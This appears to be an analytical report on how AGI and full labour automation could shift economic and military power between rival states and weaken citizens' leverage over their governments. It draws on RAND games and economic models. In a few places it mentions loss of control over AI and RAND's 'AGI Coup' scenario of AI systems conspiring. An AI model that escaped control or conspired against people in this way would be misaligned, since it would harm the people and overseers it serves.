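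Even if better AI speeds up AI research, the gap between two blocs may not keep growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) separates two processes that RAND combines in λx. In its model, better AI speeds up research in both blocs, while the follower copies enough each month to close a fixed fraction of the gap. If the leader's faster research would widen the gap by 3 per cent a month but copying closes 5 per cent, the gap shrinks even though both blocs are undergoing an intelligence explosion. For λx to be positive, the leader's research must speed up enough to overcome both copying and diminishing returns.

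So far, the United States has not turned its lead in hardware into a lasting lead in technology. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Yet MeriTalk (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual survey of AI, puts the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

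This is some evidence against the higher values of β. A tenfold hardware lead is a gap of 2.3. If the United States had the same lead in deployment and β were 0.5, the middle of the range, American technology should be pulling ahead by a factor of about three every year, less whatever China copied. The American lead in deployment may be much smaller than its lead in hardware, and scores on AI tests are not the same as productivity. AGI might also learn much more from use than today's systems do. But anyone who thinks β is high needs to explain why such a large hardware lead has produced such a small lead in technology.

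Sytsma replies to a similar point about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model appeared to match leading American ones in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. The reply is that efficiency gains can close a gap in AI models without closing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. That is true, and in the model a lead in deployment raises income even when technology is equal. But the follower also catches up in deployment and hardware unless something keeps reopening those gaps. Without an intelligence explosion, the lead lasts in the model only if the leader keeps turning deployment into better technology. The narrow gap between American and Chinese AI models gives some reason to doubt that this will happen.

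### What can the follower do?

Sytsma also asks whether a follower could escape after the leader became five times as rich. The simulations restart from that moment with one of two policies in place for the rest of the 20 years.

Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supplies it needs to build more data centres. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by a fifth, lowers λx by 0.04 and tightens the hardware limit. Ecosystem containment keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. At medium strength, it cuts ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth. The strong versions of both policies make these changes 50% larger, and the weak versions make them 50% smaller.

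| Policy | Averts a hundredfold gap with an intelligence explosion | Averts it without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial fails to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delays the gap by an average of 1.3 years in the explosion cases and 6.9 years in the others. The second column of percentages is based on only about 80 runs.

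The contrast between the columns follows closely from how the policies are defined. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. Positive values of λx run up to 0.50, so only 12 per cent of them are small enough for the policy to make them negative. In the rest, the technology gap keeps reinforcing itself and the policy can only slow its growth. The 12 per cent is close to the 11.5 per cent in the table partly by coincidence, since runs with a low λx were less likely to reach a hundredfold gap. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would presumably have looked much more effective. The simulations cannot show which of these reductions a real government could achieve.

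Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. In the explosion cases, strong denial works about a quarter of the time if it starts early, and its success rate falls quickly as the gap widens. The conclusion is less convincing for the other cases, where strong denial is about equally effective across a range of early starting points, and moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap triples the success rate.

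A follower would also find it hard to carry out such a policy. Today the leader, the United States, restricts China's access to chips, but in these simulations the poorer bloc has to restrict the richer one. It might manage this if it controlled a supplier that the leader could not replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML. Otherwise, it would have to persuade other countries to give up trade with a partner five times as rich as the follower. In the model, the policies cost the follower nothing and the leader does not retaliate.

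### What if AI still needs people?

In an appendix, Sytsma replaces perfect substitution with a formula in which people and AI can be harder to exchange. Labour per person becomes

(1 + (ηa)^ε)^(1/ε)

where a is the number of AI agents per person, η is what each agent is worth relative to a person, and ε depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other (ε = (σ − 1)/σ). With perfect substitution, ε is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 + ηa.

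Suppose a bloc has AI labour equivalent to nine people for every human worker. If AI and human labour are perfect substitutes, 10 per cent more AI raises the bloc's total labour by about 9 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2, the gain is about 7.5 per cent. Imperfect substitution therefore weakens every feedback loop that runs through deployment, but Sytsma finds that this weakening disappears as AI comes to dominate the labour supply, so a lasting lead remains possible.

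That result holds only if σ is above 1. Below 1, people and AI are complements, as in the bottleneck arguments above. With the σ of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, a bloc that went from one AI worker-equivalent per person to an unlimited number would raise its labour by only 26 per cent. That estimate may have little bearing on AGI, but if complementarity stayed that strong across the economy, a lead in deployment could not make one bloc many times richer than the other. The appendix gives the algebra but does not rerun the simulations, so it is unclear how many of the hundredfold gaps would remain.

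Many of the model's results might hold without perfect substitution, because most depend more on the technology gap. In the model, better technology multiplies all labour, human and artificial. If λx is positive, the leader's people become more productive without limit even if AI never replaces them. This relies on another strong assumption, that a lead in AI becomes a lead in every kind of work. An AI that is very good at improving AI might barely raise a human welder's output. If so, the technology gap would widen the income gap mainly through the jobs that AI could take over, and the results would again depend on substitution.

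Another appendix lists what the model leaves out. Each bloc produces a single good, so no industry can be harder to automate than another. Hardware is a single quantity, although shortages of chips and electricity would call for different remedies. Progress is smooth, so a follower cannot overtake the leader through a sudden breakthrough. Copying happens at a fixed rate, and the model does not include the trade, investment and migration through which it would take place.

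In the model, both blocs also save the same share of their income when capital adjusts slowly. But a follower that saved more than the leader might close a gap that is permanent in the model. A follower might also close it by winning allies, but the model has only two blocs and no third countries. Sytsma also cautions that the model tracks incomes, not military or political power.

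## Does output without workers turn into military and political power?

A country a hundred times as rich as its rival is not necessarily a hundred times as powerful. Political scientists already disagree about how to measure power, and an automated country would rank very differently depending on which measure they used.

### Counting people or counting output

The Composite Index of National Capability, the most widely used measure of national power, comes from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a dataset that covers 1816 to 2022. The index averages a country's shares of the world's total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. The first three of these six components count people, so half of the score depends on how many people a country has, and no component measures chips directly.

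The index therefore favours populous countries. In 2007 it put China at 19.9 per cent of the world's capability and the United States at 14.2 per cent. Size can also be a poor guide to who will win a war. Britain won the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century with a force of 7,000 against 800,000 Chinese soldiers, although China's economy and defence budget were more than twice as large as Britain's.

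In 2018 Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, proposed measuring national power by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* explains that total output doesn't subtract what a country has to spend at home before it can use anything abroad. A poor country with a billion people produces a great deal, but most of it goes to feeding and governing them. According to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of Beckley's book, he also uses GDP per person as a rough guide to military efficiency.

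The two blocs from the start of this report show how much the choice of measure matters. The larger has 500 million workers and the smaller 50 million. Automation gives the larger bloc 100 million AI agents and the smaller one 400 million, with each agent worth two workers. The table assumes that the two blocs make up the whole world and have equal technology. It also assumes that their city dwellers and soldiers are in the same ratio as their workers, and that steel, energy and military spending rise in line with output.

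| | Larger bloc, before | Smaller bloc, before | Larger bloc, after | Smaller bloc, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (millions of workers' worth) | 500 | 50 | 700 | 850 |
| Composite index | 91% | 9% | 68% | 32% |
| Output × output per worker | 500 | 50 | 980 | 14,450 |

After automation, the smaller bloc produces more than the larger one. It still scores less than half as high on the composite index, because the index does not count robots that replace soldiers as military personnel. By Beckley's formula, the smaller bloc is about fifteen times as powerful as the larger one.

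Neither result is convincing. If machines did all the work, a country that lost half its people would produce as much as before, and its score on Beckley's formula would double. The country would have more to spare because it would have fewer people to support, but the formula overstates the gain. If each worker's household uses half a unit of output, subtracting that consumption from total output leaves the larger bloc with 450 units and the smaller one with 825, or 1.8 times as much.

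A Carnegie Endowment paper rejects using a single figure for national power, because power has many dimensions and always depends on the relationship between particular actors. The smaller bloc might buy enough drones with its 825 units to overrun a weak neighbour, yet fail to persuade a nuclear-armed rival to give up a province.

### How AGI might change the balance of power

*Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, proposes five ways AGI could affect the US-China rivalry: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI, and political effects that follow from the others. It does not reduce these to a single figure.

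Economic growth depends most on full labour automation. Influence over information hardly depends on it, since software can write propaganda and run the platforms that carry it. Military capabilities fall in between, because an AI can break into a rival's networks without a factory, but a missile it designs still needs workers or robots to build it. The first country to reach AGI could become richer but less powerful if it lost control of the AI or faced political upheaval at home.

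CNAS also describes four phases, in which both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is on the cusp of it, then only one has it, and finally both do. It warns that these phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. Robots make this more likely, because a country might have AGI in a data centre for years before its shipyards ran without welders, and its rivals could see the shipyards much more easily than the software. They might have to choose a response with little information.

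Governments could also misjudge a rival's aims. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but that China's AI community is not organised around it as Silicon Valley is, and may never be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) likewise cites evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models while China concentrates on putting AI to use.

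### Does it matter more to invent a technology or to spread it?

China's approach may be the better one if the political scientist Jeffrey Ding is right. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook the other powers by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. It could do this because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but was slower than the United States to use computers in the rest of its economy.

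A country with worse AI can get more out of it if its firms use it for more of what it can do. Suppose American AI can do 80 per cent of the economy's tasks but firms use it for only a fifth of those, while Chinese AI can do 60 per cent and firms use it for half. AI then does 16 per cent of the work in the United States and 30 per cent in China.

AGI might undermine this argument, because it could help itself spread. In Ding's account, countries differ mainly in how many people have the skills to adapt a technology to each factory and office. AGI would supply as many engineers as a country had compute to run. If skills were the only obstacle, firms in both countries would soon use AI for everything it could do, and the United States would lead by 80 per cent to 60.

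Manufacturing and collective decisions are obstacles too. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon notes that an AGI might have a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but somebody would still have to build the factories. The armed forces would also have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, and the people involved have conflicting interests and know things they do not share. Fearon points out that there are mathematical limits on how well any procedure can combine such preferences, and that more intelligence does not remove them.

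He therefore expects a delay between almost any AGI-generated idea and its military use. He thinks the most important military effect may come from using AGI to make the defence industry far more efficient, and that this probably depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

Ding's argument still seems to apply in a different form. Training engineers would matter less, and the willingness of owners, generals and regulators to let machines replace what they already have would matter more. Full labour automation, as defined at the start, does not guarantee that willingness, because the definition does not include adoption. A government could avoid some of the resistance by building new factories and military units from scratch, as the United States and China do in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*. It would then need land, electricity and machines, and trained engineers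 would hardly matter.

### Why a country might strike first

An expected shift in power can cause a war that neither side would otherwise want. Suppose a leader and a follower share benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. If they fought today, the follower would have an even chance of winning everything but would lose 15 in the fighting, so it would expect to gain 35 (0.5 × 100 − 15). An equal split would give it 50 without a fight.

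But suppose the leader's arms factories will run themselves within a year, cutting the follower's chance of winning to 10 per cent. Fighting over the remaining 90 would then bring the follower 9 on average and cost it 15. It would lose more by fighting than by giving in, so the leader could stop sharing. The leader can promise to go on sharing, and may mean it, but nobody could enforce the promise. The follower therefore has to compare the 35 it expects from fighting now with the 5 it would receive in the first year.

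Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they see several reasons to doubt that AI would lead to one. Superintelligence remains theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless.

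These reasons could weaken quickly. Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A crisis could also begin over Taiwan, which is already a source of dispute between the United States and China and produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. CNAS recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to work out when and how they would act against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes includes military strikes on data centres among the options to consider. Preparing for such a strike might itself alarm China.

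War could also start because governments misjudge the current balance of power. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way governments count planes and missiles. If one country has secretly broken into the other's military networks, both may enter a confrontation expecting to win.

Full labour automation would shift power more slowly than an intelligence explosion would, and the shift would be easier to see because satellites can photograph new factories and power stations. In Sytsma's simulations, the leader typically needed about ten years to become a hundred times as rich as the follower, even with an intelligence explosion. The follower would have time to negotiate or catch up, and much better evidence that waiting was making its position worse.

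### Would nuclear weapons still protect a poorer country?

Fearon argues that even enormous growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on the size of its armed forces, and so on its population and economy. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny beside theirs, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

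Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. With nuclear weapons, it becomes more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. In the example above, each side might lose 1,000 from a war with nuclear weapons instead of 15. The follower would no longer gain by striking first, and the leader could no longer safely take everything later.

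To escape this situation, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop any from reaching their targets. Fearon considers both unlikely even with superintelligence. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at the same moment. The strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The rival could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move its forces at random.

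Missile defence is harder still. If a system had an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 200 incoming warheads, at least one would get through 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Fearon adds that a rival facing a near-perfect defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country instead.

An automated economy could also build far more hardware. Suppose the leader built three layers of missile defence, each of which stopped 90 per cent of the warheads that reached it. Together the layers would stop 99.9 per cent of warheads, and if 200 were fired, they would stop all of them about 82 per cent of the time. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income might struggle to build enough extra missiles and decoys to keep up. But few governments would attack if they faced an 18 per cent chance of losing at least one city, and the risk would be higher if the layers shared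 software and failed together.

The protection that nuclear weapons provide also has limits. Most countries have none, and Fearon expects AGI to make armed forces better at taking territory from those countries or defending it against them. A nuclear power might also lose marginal territory that it would not risk its cities to keep. An automated economy could therefore give a country a great deal of power over most of the world without enabling it to conquer China, Russia or the United States. A nuclear arsenal also cannot force other countries to sell chips or AI services to its owner.

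Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence in deterrence. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly believed its missiles were about to become useless might use them or strike the project it feared. Mueller suggests that the country ahead in AGI could protect its facilities, threaten retaliation, or offer reassurance such as access to the technology. Threats work poorly against sabotage because the victim may not know who did it.

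### Would faster development be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close a rival is. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other's strength and intentions, and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps argues that rapid and visible progress would shorten the equivalent period for AI. AGI could then help governments forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or new sanctions, and so avoid wars that begin with a misunderstanding.

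Kreps's argument requires development to be visible as well as fast. She assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of what rivals can do. But Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy. Kreps herself acknowledges that a country that opens up while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, add that outsiders often cannot tell civilian AI from military AI. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military systems recognisable. Full labour automation would make it harder to tell the two apart. A factory that builds household robots without human workers might switch to military drones by changing little more than its software and parts.

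Clear information would not prevent every war. In the example of the leader and the follower, both countries know all the figures, and the follower still does better by fighting because the leader cannot commit to sharing in the future. A better forecast would only make that more obvious. Kreps offers a remedy for wars that begin with miscalculation, but accurate knowledge of a coming shift in power could also start a war.

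Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the collection that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners. He notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside experts now have only days or weeks to test a model before its release, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for months. Brundage wants common safety standards, with inspections to check that everyone follows them.

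### When does it pay to race?

Abraham and colleagues model the incentives as a simple game. Each of two countries chooses to develop AGI carefully or to accelerate. The first to reach AGI gains A, and the other gains B from using the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm of c, for example because someone loses control of an AI system.

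Accelerating while the other country is careful raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. It therefore pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, so the left-hand side is 1.6. The table shows what a country can expect when c is 1 and when c is 3.

| Country's choice | Rival is careful, c = 1 | Rival accelerates, c = 1 | Rival is careful, c = 3 | Rival accelerates, c = 3 |
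|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop carefully | 6 | 3.4 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Accelerate | 6.6 | 5 | 4.6 | 3 |

When c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 5 when they could have had 6 by being careful. When c is 3, each country does best by matching its rival, so careful development is stable if each trusts the other to stick to it. If that trust fails, both accelerate and get 3.

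Expectations about automation affect the model through A − B. If the first country to reach AGI can automate its industry and keep its rival from doing the same, A might be 20 instead of 10. The left-hand side then rises to 3.6, and racing is the better choice even when c is 3. But if the second country can soon automate too, B might rise to 12. That brings the left-hand side back to 1.6, and careful development is stable again. Full labour automation encourages a race in this model only if the winner can keep most of the benefit.

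The model also assumes that a second country does no extra harm by joining the race, so a country always does better to accelerate once its rival has. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racing countries might be more dangerous than one. If c were 3 with one country racing and 6 with both, a country whose rival accelerated would receive 1.4 by developing carefully and 0 by accelerating. Careful development would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

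In a longer version of the game, countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. They can cooperate more easily when AGI seems distant, because the benefits of ordinary AI progress in the meantime matter more. When c is 1 and each country sticks to its initial choice, a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round means careful development is stable if it earns at least 0.07 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 0.6 more. Countries that can change course can also threaten to race if the other does, but only if they can detect cheating.

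A more recent RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is less hopeful about repeated play. It begins with a game in which cooperation would bring the United States and China the fastest growth, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Adding repeated rounds, powerful new weapons or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when the game includes growing dangers to both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control. In both papers, a shared danger can give rivals a reason to hold back.

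Other RAND researchers suggest ways to make the race less urgent. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and reassurance in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on withstanding whatever AI brings, including an adversary's new weapons, instead of on winning. In the game, this raises B because coming second does less damage. With A at 20 and c at 3, raising B from 2 to 6 lowers the left-hand side from 3.6 to 2.8, which makes careful development stable. But measures that also reduced the shared harm would lower c, and if c fell below 2.8, racing would again be the better choice.

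## What happens inside a state that no longer needs workers?

Most of the scenarios so far treat each country as a single player. In the racing game, "the United States" or "China" receives the payoff. The incomes in Sytsma's model are averages, which would be the same even if a thousand people owned every machine. A country could therefore win while most of its people gained nothing. Full labour automation could make that more likely, because the government would no longer need most citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

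### How citizens could lose their leverage

*Forging a New AGI Social Contract* describes the modern bargain between citizens and the state. Citizens work and pay tax on their earnings, and in return they expect protection, economic security and a reward for hard work. Governments have had selfish reasons to keep this bargain. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that advanced economies responded to the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution by building welfare states to stave off socialist revolutions.

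Rulers have also needed soldiers. Carvalho mentions the samurai, Japan's warrior class, whose skill with the sword was no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The rifle made large numbers of ordinary people useful in war, and robot soldiers could make them less useful. Robots would also carry out orders that people might refuse. In 1917 the Russian tsar fell after soldiers in Petrograd stopped shooting at crowds and joined them.

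Suppose a ruler has an income of 100, two-thirds of it from taxes on work, and protesters demand 20. If a strike could halve the amount of work people do, refusing would cost the ruler 33, so giving in is cheaper. Once machines provide 95 of the 100, the same strike would cost only 2.5. The protesters could still threaten a revolt. If there is a one-in-four chance that the army would side with them and the ruler would lose everything, the expected loss is 25, and the ruler should still pay. If robots guard the palace and that chance falls to one in a hundred, the expected loss is 1, which is less than the protesters are demanding.

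*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a state that no longer needs workers to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of on taxes. Many rentier states have done less for ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that taxes wages recovers some of its school spending when the pupils grow up and find jobs. A government that lives on oil recovers much less, and one that lives on the output of machines might recover nothing.

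Carvalho takes the argument furthest. He expects that once machines end the mutual dependence between the owners of capital and everyone else, elites will have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and none to support a basic income. They might withdraw from society and eventually see no reason for the rest of the population to exist. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

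Two other mechanisms could make citizens' loss of leverage worse. First, governments that are desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals might exempt AI companies from ordinary regulation, and the companies might then absorb much of the economy and become part of the security state. They could cut off a country's AI, which would be equivalent to a national strike, so they would hold a power that workers used to have. Carvalho notes that this depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up, whereas the loss of citizens' leverage does not. Second, people may stop learning skills if they expect machines to outdo them, which would make them easier to replace.

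The argument is weakest where it assumes that a state with no economic reason to share income will stop sharing it. Governments already pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again and could not fight in a war. Pensioners do have some power, because they can vote and have relatives who work. But their example suggests that people can keep a large share of a country's income long after employers stop needing them, if elections still decide who governs.

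*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how citizens could lose influence without anyone trying to take it from them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on people to run them, and that ordinary incentives could reduce that dependence even without a single large advance in AI. A tax office might let AI assess simple returns, then difficult ones, and then draft the rules, because each step saves money. By then, few officials would understand the system well enough to object to its decisions. Unlike RAND's AGI Coup, this process does not require AI systems to conspire against anyone.

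### What oil states do and do not show

Qatar levies no income tax on salaries and gives its citizens free schooling and healthcare, but they cannot vote out the emir. Citizens of an automated state might similarly live well on a government payment but have no way to object if the government cut it.

The great majority of Qatar's workers are foreigners, so the state hardly needs its own citizens' labour. This counts against Carvalho's claim that elites would have no incentive to share, since Qatar's rulers evidently have one. But citizens are a small minority of residents, and the foreigners who do most of the work receive much less.

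Norway is a major oil exporter and a stable democracy. It was already a democracy when companies found oil in its part of the North Sea in 1969, whereas Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when companies found oil there in 1938. The political differences between the two countries today may therefore come from their older institutions rather than from oil. Norway's experience is encouraging for countries that are already democracies when AI income arrives.

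Norway's example is less encouraging about full automation, because Norwegians still staff the country's hospitals, ministries and armed forces, and pay tax on their wages. No oil state has tested whether its institutions would survive if the government needed nobody.

### Could citizens secure a share in time?

Citizens can use their leverage while they still have it. American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 and demanded a ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. Dorrell writes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that they failed to get the ban but won protection against fully automated equipment. A year earlier, Hollywood screenwriters had won limits on using AI in scripts. Dorrell also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects a "massive fight" once AI visibly changes people's lives.

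Such resistance is a problem for accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence a little at a time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that these accounts share the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption. A government that feared losing an election might interrupt that progress, for example by restricting driverless lorries or taxing data centres.

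Voters might also wait too long. Carvalho cites a 2023 survey in which 62 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28 per cent expected it to affect their own job. Nearly all American businesses still report that AI has not changed how many people they employ, so most voters have little personal experience to prompt them to act.

Even if voters act early, they face the same problem as the weaker country in the previous section, which could not trust its rival to keep sharing. A parliament can pass a law that guarantees everyone an income, but a later government can repeal it. Today, a government that did so would risk strikes and a revolt. Under full automation, the guarantee would depend only on courts, elections and the consciences of the people in charge.

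Sharing would at least cost the owners little. In the earlier example of a growing machine economy, workers initially produced 60 units and machines 40, and after thirty years the machines produced about 700. If the workers then lost all their pay, the owners could replace it with about 9 per cent of the machines' output. Even fairly selfish owners could agree to that, especially if refusing carried even a small risk of revolution.

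Governments would first have to change how they collect taxes. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, notes that taxes on labour provide two-thirds of American federal revenue. Dorrell puts the British figure at 46 per cent. Governments would not necessarily lose all of this money, because they could tax whoever received the income that stopped going to workers.

Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers receive 60, and the government taxes wages at 20 per cent. The table shows what happens to its revenue if machines do all the work and total income stays the same.

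| Tax on income from capital | Revenue before | Revenue after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18 | 15 | −17% |
| 5% | 14 | 5 | −64% |

The loss of tax revenue is modest if the government taxes owners almost as heavily as workers, and severe if it does not. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, simulate a complete replacement of human workers and a transition in which AI displaces 10 per cent of them, and find that federal revenue is highly vulnerable. Their results depend on whether displaced workers find new jobs and on whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or only what AI costs to run. The government can tax a monopolist's profits, but when AI is sold at cost, much of the gain goes to customers as lower prices instead of becoming taxable profit.

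Taxes on capital also have drawbacks. Dorrell describes research at the International Monetary Fund in which a 15 per cent tax on income from capital in Britain reduced inequality but cost households more than twice as much income as it raised in revenue. Owners can also move their capital abroad. And if a few AI companies paid for most of what a government did, it would depend on them rather than on its citizens for revenue, and officials might listen to them more than to voters.

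In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies, partly by whether they would protect people's agency and democratic power as well as their incomes. A related paper with the same title covers 24 policies and favours a negative income tax, which pays people part of the difference between their income and a set threshold. With a threshold of $40,000 and a rate of 50 per cent, someone who earned $20,000 would receive $10,000, and someone who earned nothing would receive $20,000. The payment rises automatically when people lose their jobs, so the government would not have to predict how far automation will go. But recipients would still rely on the government to keep paying.

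Owning capital might give citizens a more secure income than a government payment. In June 2026 Amodei suggested universal capital accounts as an alternative to a basic income, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Suggested That Hyper-Addictive Video Games Could Be Used...* If every citizen owned part of the machines, a government would have to confiscate property to stop the income, which is harder to do quietly than cutting a benefit.

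But a fair division at the start might not last. Suppose ordinary citizens own half of the machines and a small elite owns the other half. If citizens replace only the machines that wear out and spend the rest of their income, their stock stays the same. If the elite reinvests 40 per cent of its output, its stock grows by 10 per cent a year, as in the earlier example. After thirty years the citizens are no poorer, but their share of the machines has fallen from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent (1 ÷ (1 + 1.1³⁰)). A law meant to spread power as well as income would have to require the accounts to reinvest too, or limit how much anyone else could own.

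Drago and Laine doubt that laws alone will be enough, because people already gaining from AI would influence those laws. They also want decentralised technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful, which could help during a long transition. But if machines can do every job for less than a person, no tool will make most people worth hiring, and decentralised technology would help mainly by letting people own and control some of the machines.

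### What players feared in RAND's games

RAND has used its Day After AGI games to explore how institutions might cope. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with participants from government, business and civil society. The two scenarios were called "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". In the second, participants played business and civil society leaders, according to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026).

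In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put entire categories of workers out of a job very quickly. The report concludes that this could overwhelm existing safety nets, and that the broader economic and social disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Players wanted new capabilities and ready-made plans for a period in which the economy, the legitimacy of institutions and control over AI might all break down.

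Separate RAND research suggests that those tools could include a tax system that depends less on wages, the subject of Wenger's brief, and a reserve of people who can still do essential work. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that if governments and employers assume that permanent automation is imminent, training and career paths could collapse and leave too few people to keep society running. A country might need such workers if a rival sabotaged its data centres. They would also keep a little of the leverage that everyone else had lost, because they could refuse to do essential work such as running a power station.

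Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) think governments alone are unlikely to manage AI's risks in time, because private companies do most of the advanced research and the technology is moving faster than regulation. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, they use interviews, earlier research and five RAND exercises to examine what businesses and civil society could do. Relying on business has a drawback if the danger is that AI companies gain too much power.

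As in the Two Moonshots game, the players take AGI's capabilities from the script, so their agreement is not evidence that mass unemployment is coming, however often RAND runs the game. Girven says the series is meant for preparedness, not prediction. The agreement is more informative about institutions, because if people who work in government, business and charities all look for a way to support millions of unemployed people and cannot find one, probably none exists.

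The games are also a poor test of whether rulers would stop sharing wealth. Someone who plays a conscientious leader in a crisis for two hours has little reason to consider keeping the money. To study what happens when workers lose their leverage, RAND could give some players a private fortune that grows if they ignore the unemployed, and see how long the other players can still make them share it.

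### What this means for rivalry between states

A country that leads in AI could be weaker than its technology suggests. According to a RAND paper from July 2026, competition between nations depends on the benefit that remains after accidents, misuse and disruption to society. Suppose AI raises one country's output by 50 per cent, but strikes and riots then reduce that higher output by a fifth. The country's net gain is 20 per cent (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2), less than that of a rival that gained only 30 per cent but stayed calm. In RAND's Authoritarian Advantage, unrest at home is part of why the United States withdraws from world affairs.

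Citizens who expect to lose their leverage also have a reason to cause unrest early, much as a declining country has a reason to attack early. The most dangerous period for a leading country might therefore come before full automation, when millions have lost their jobs but the government still needs other people to run the ports and serve in the army. A rival could try to worsen the unrest with propaganda, which AI would make cheap to produce.

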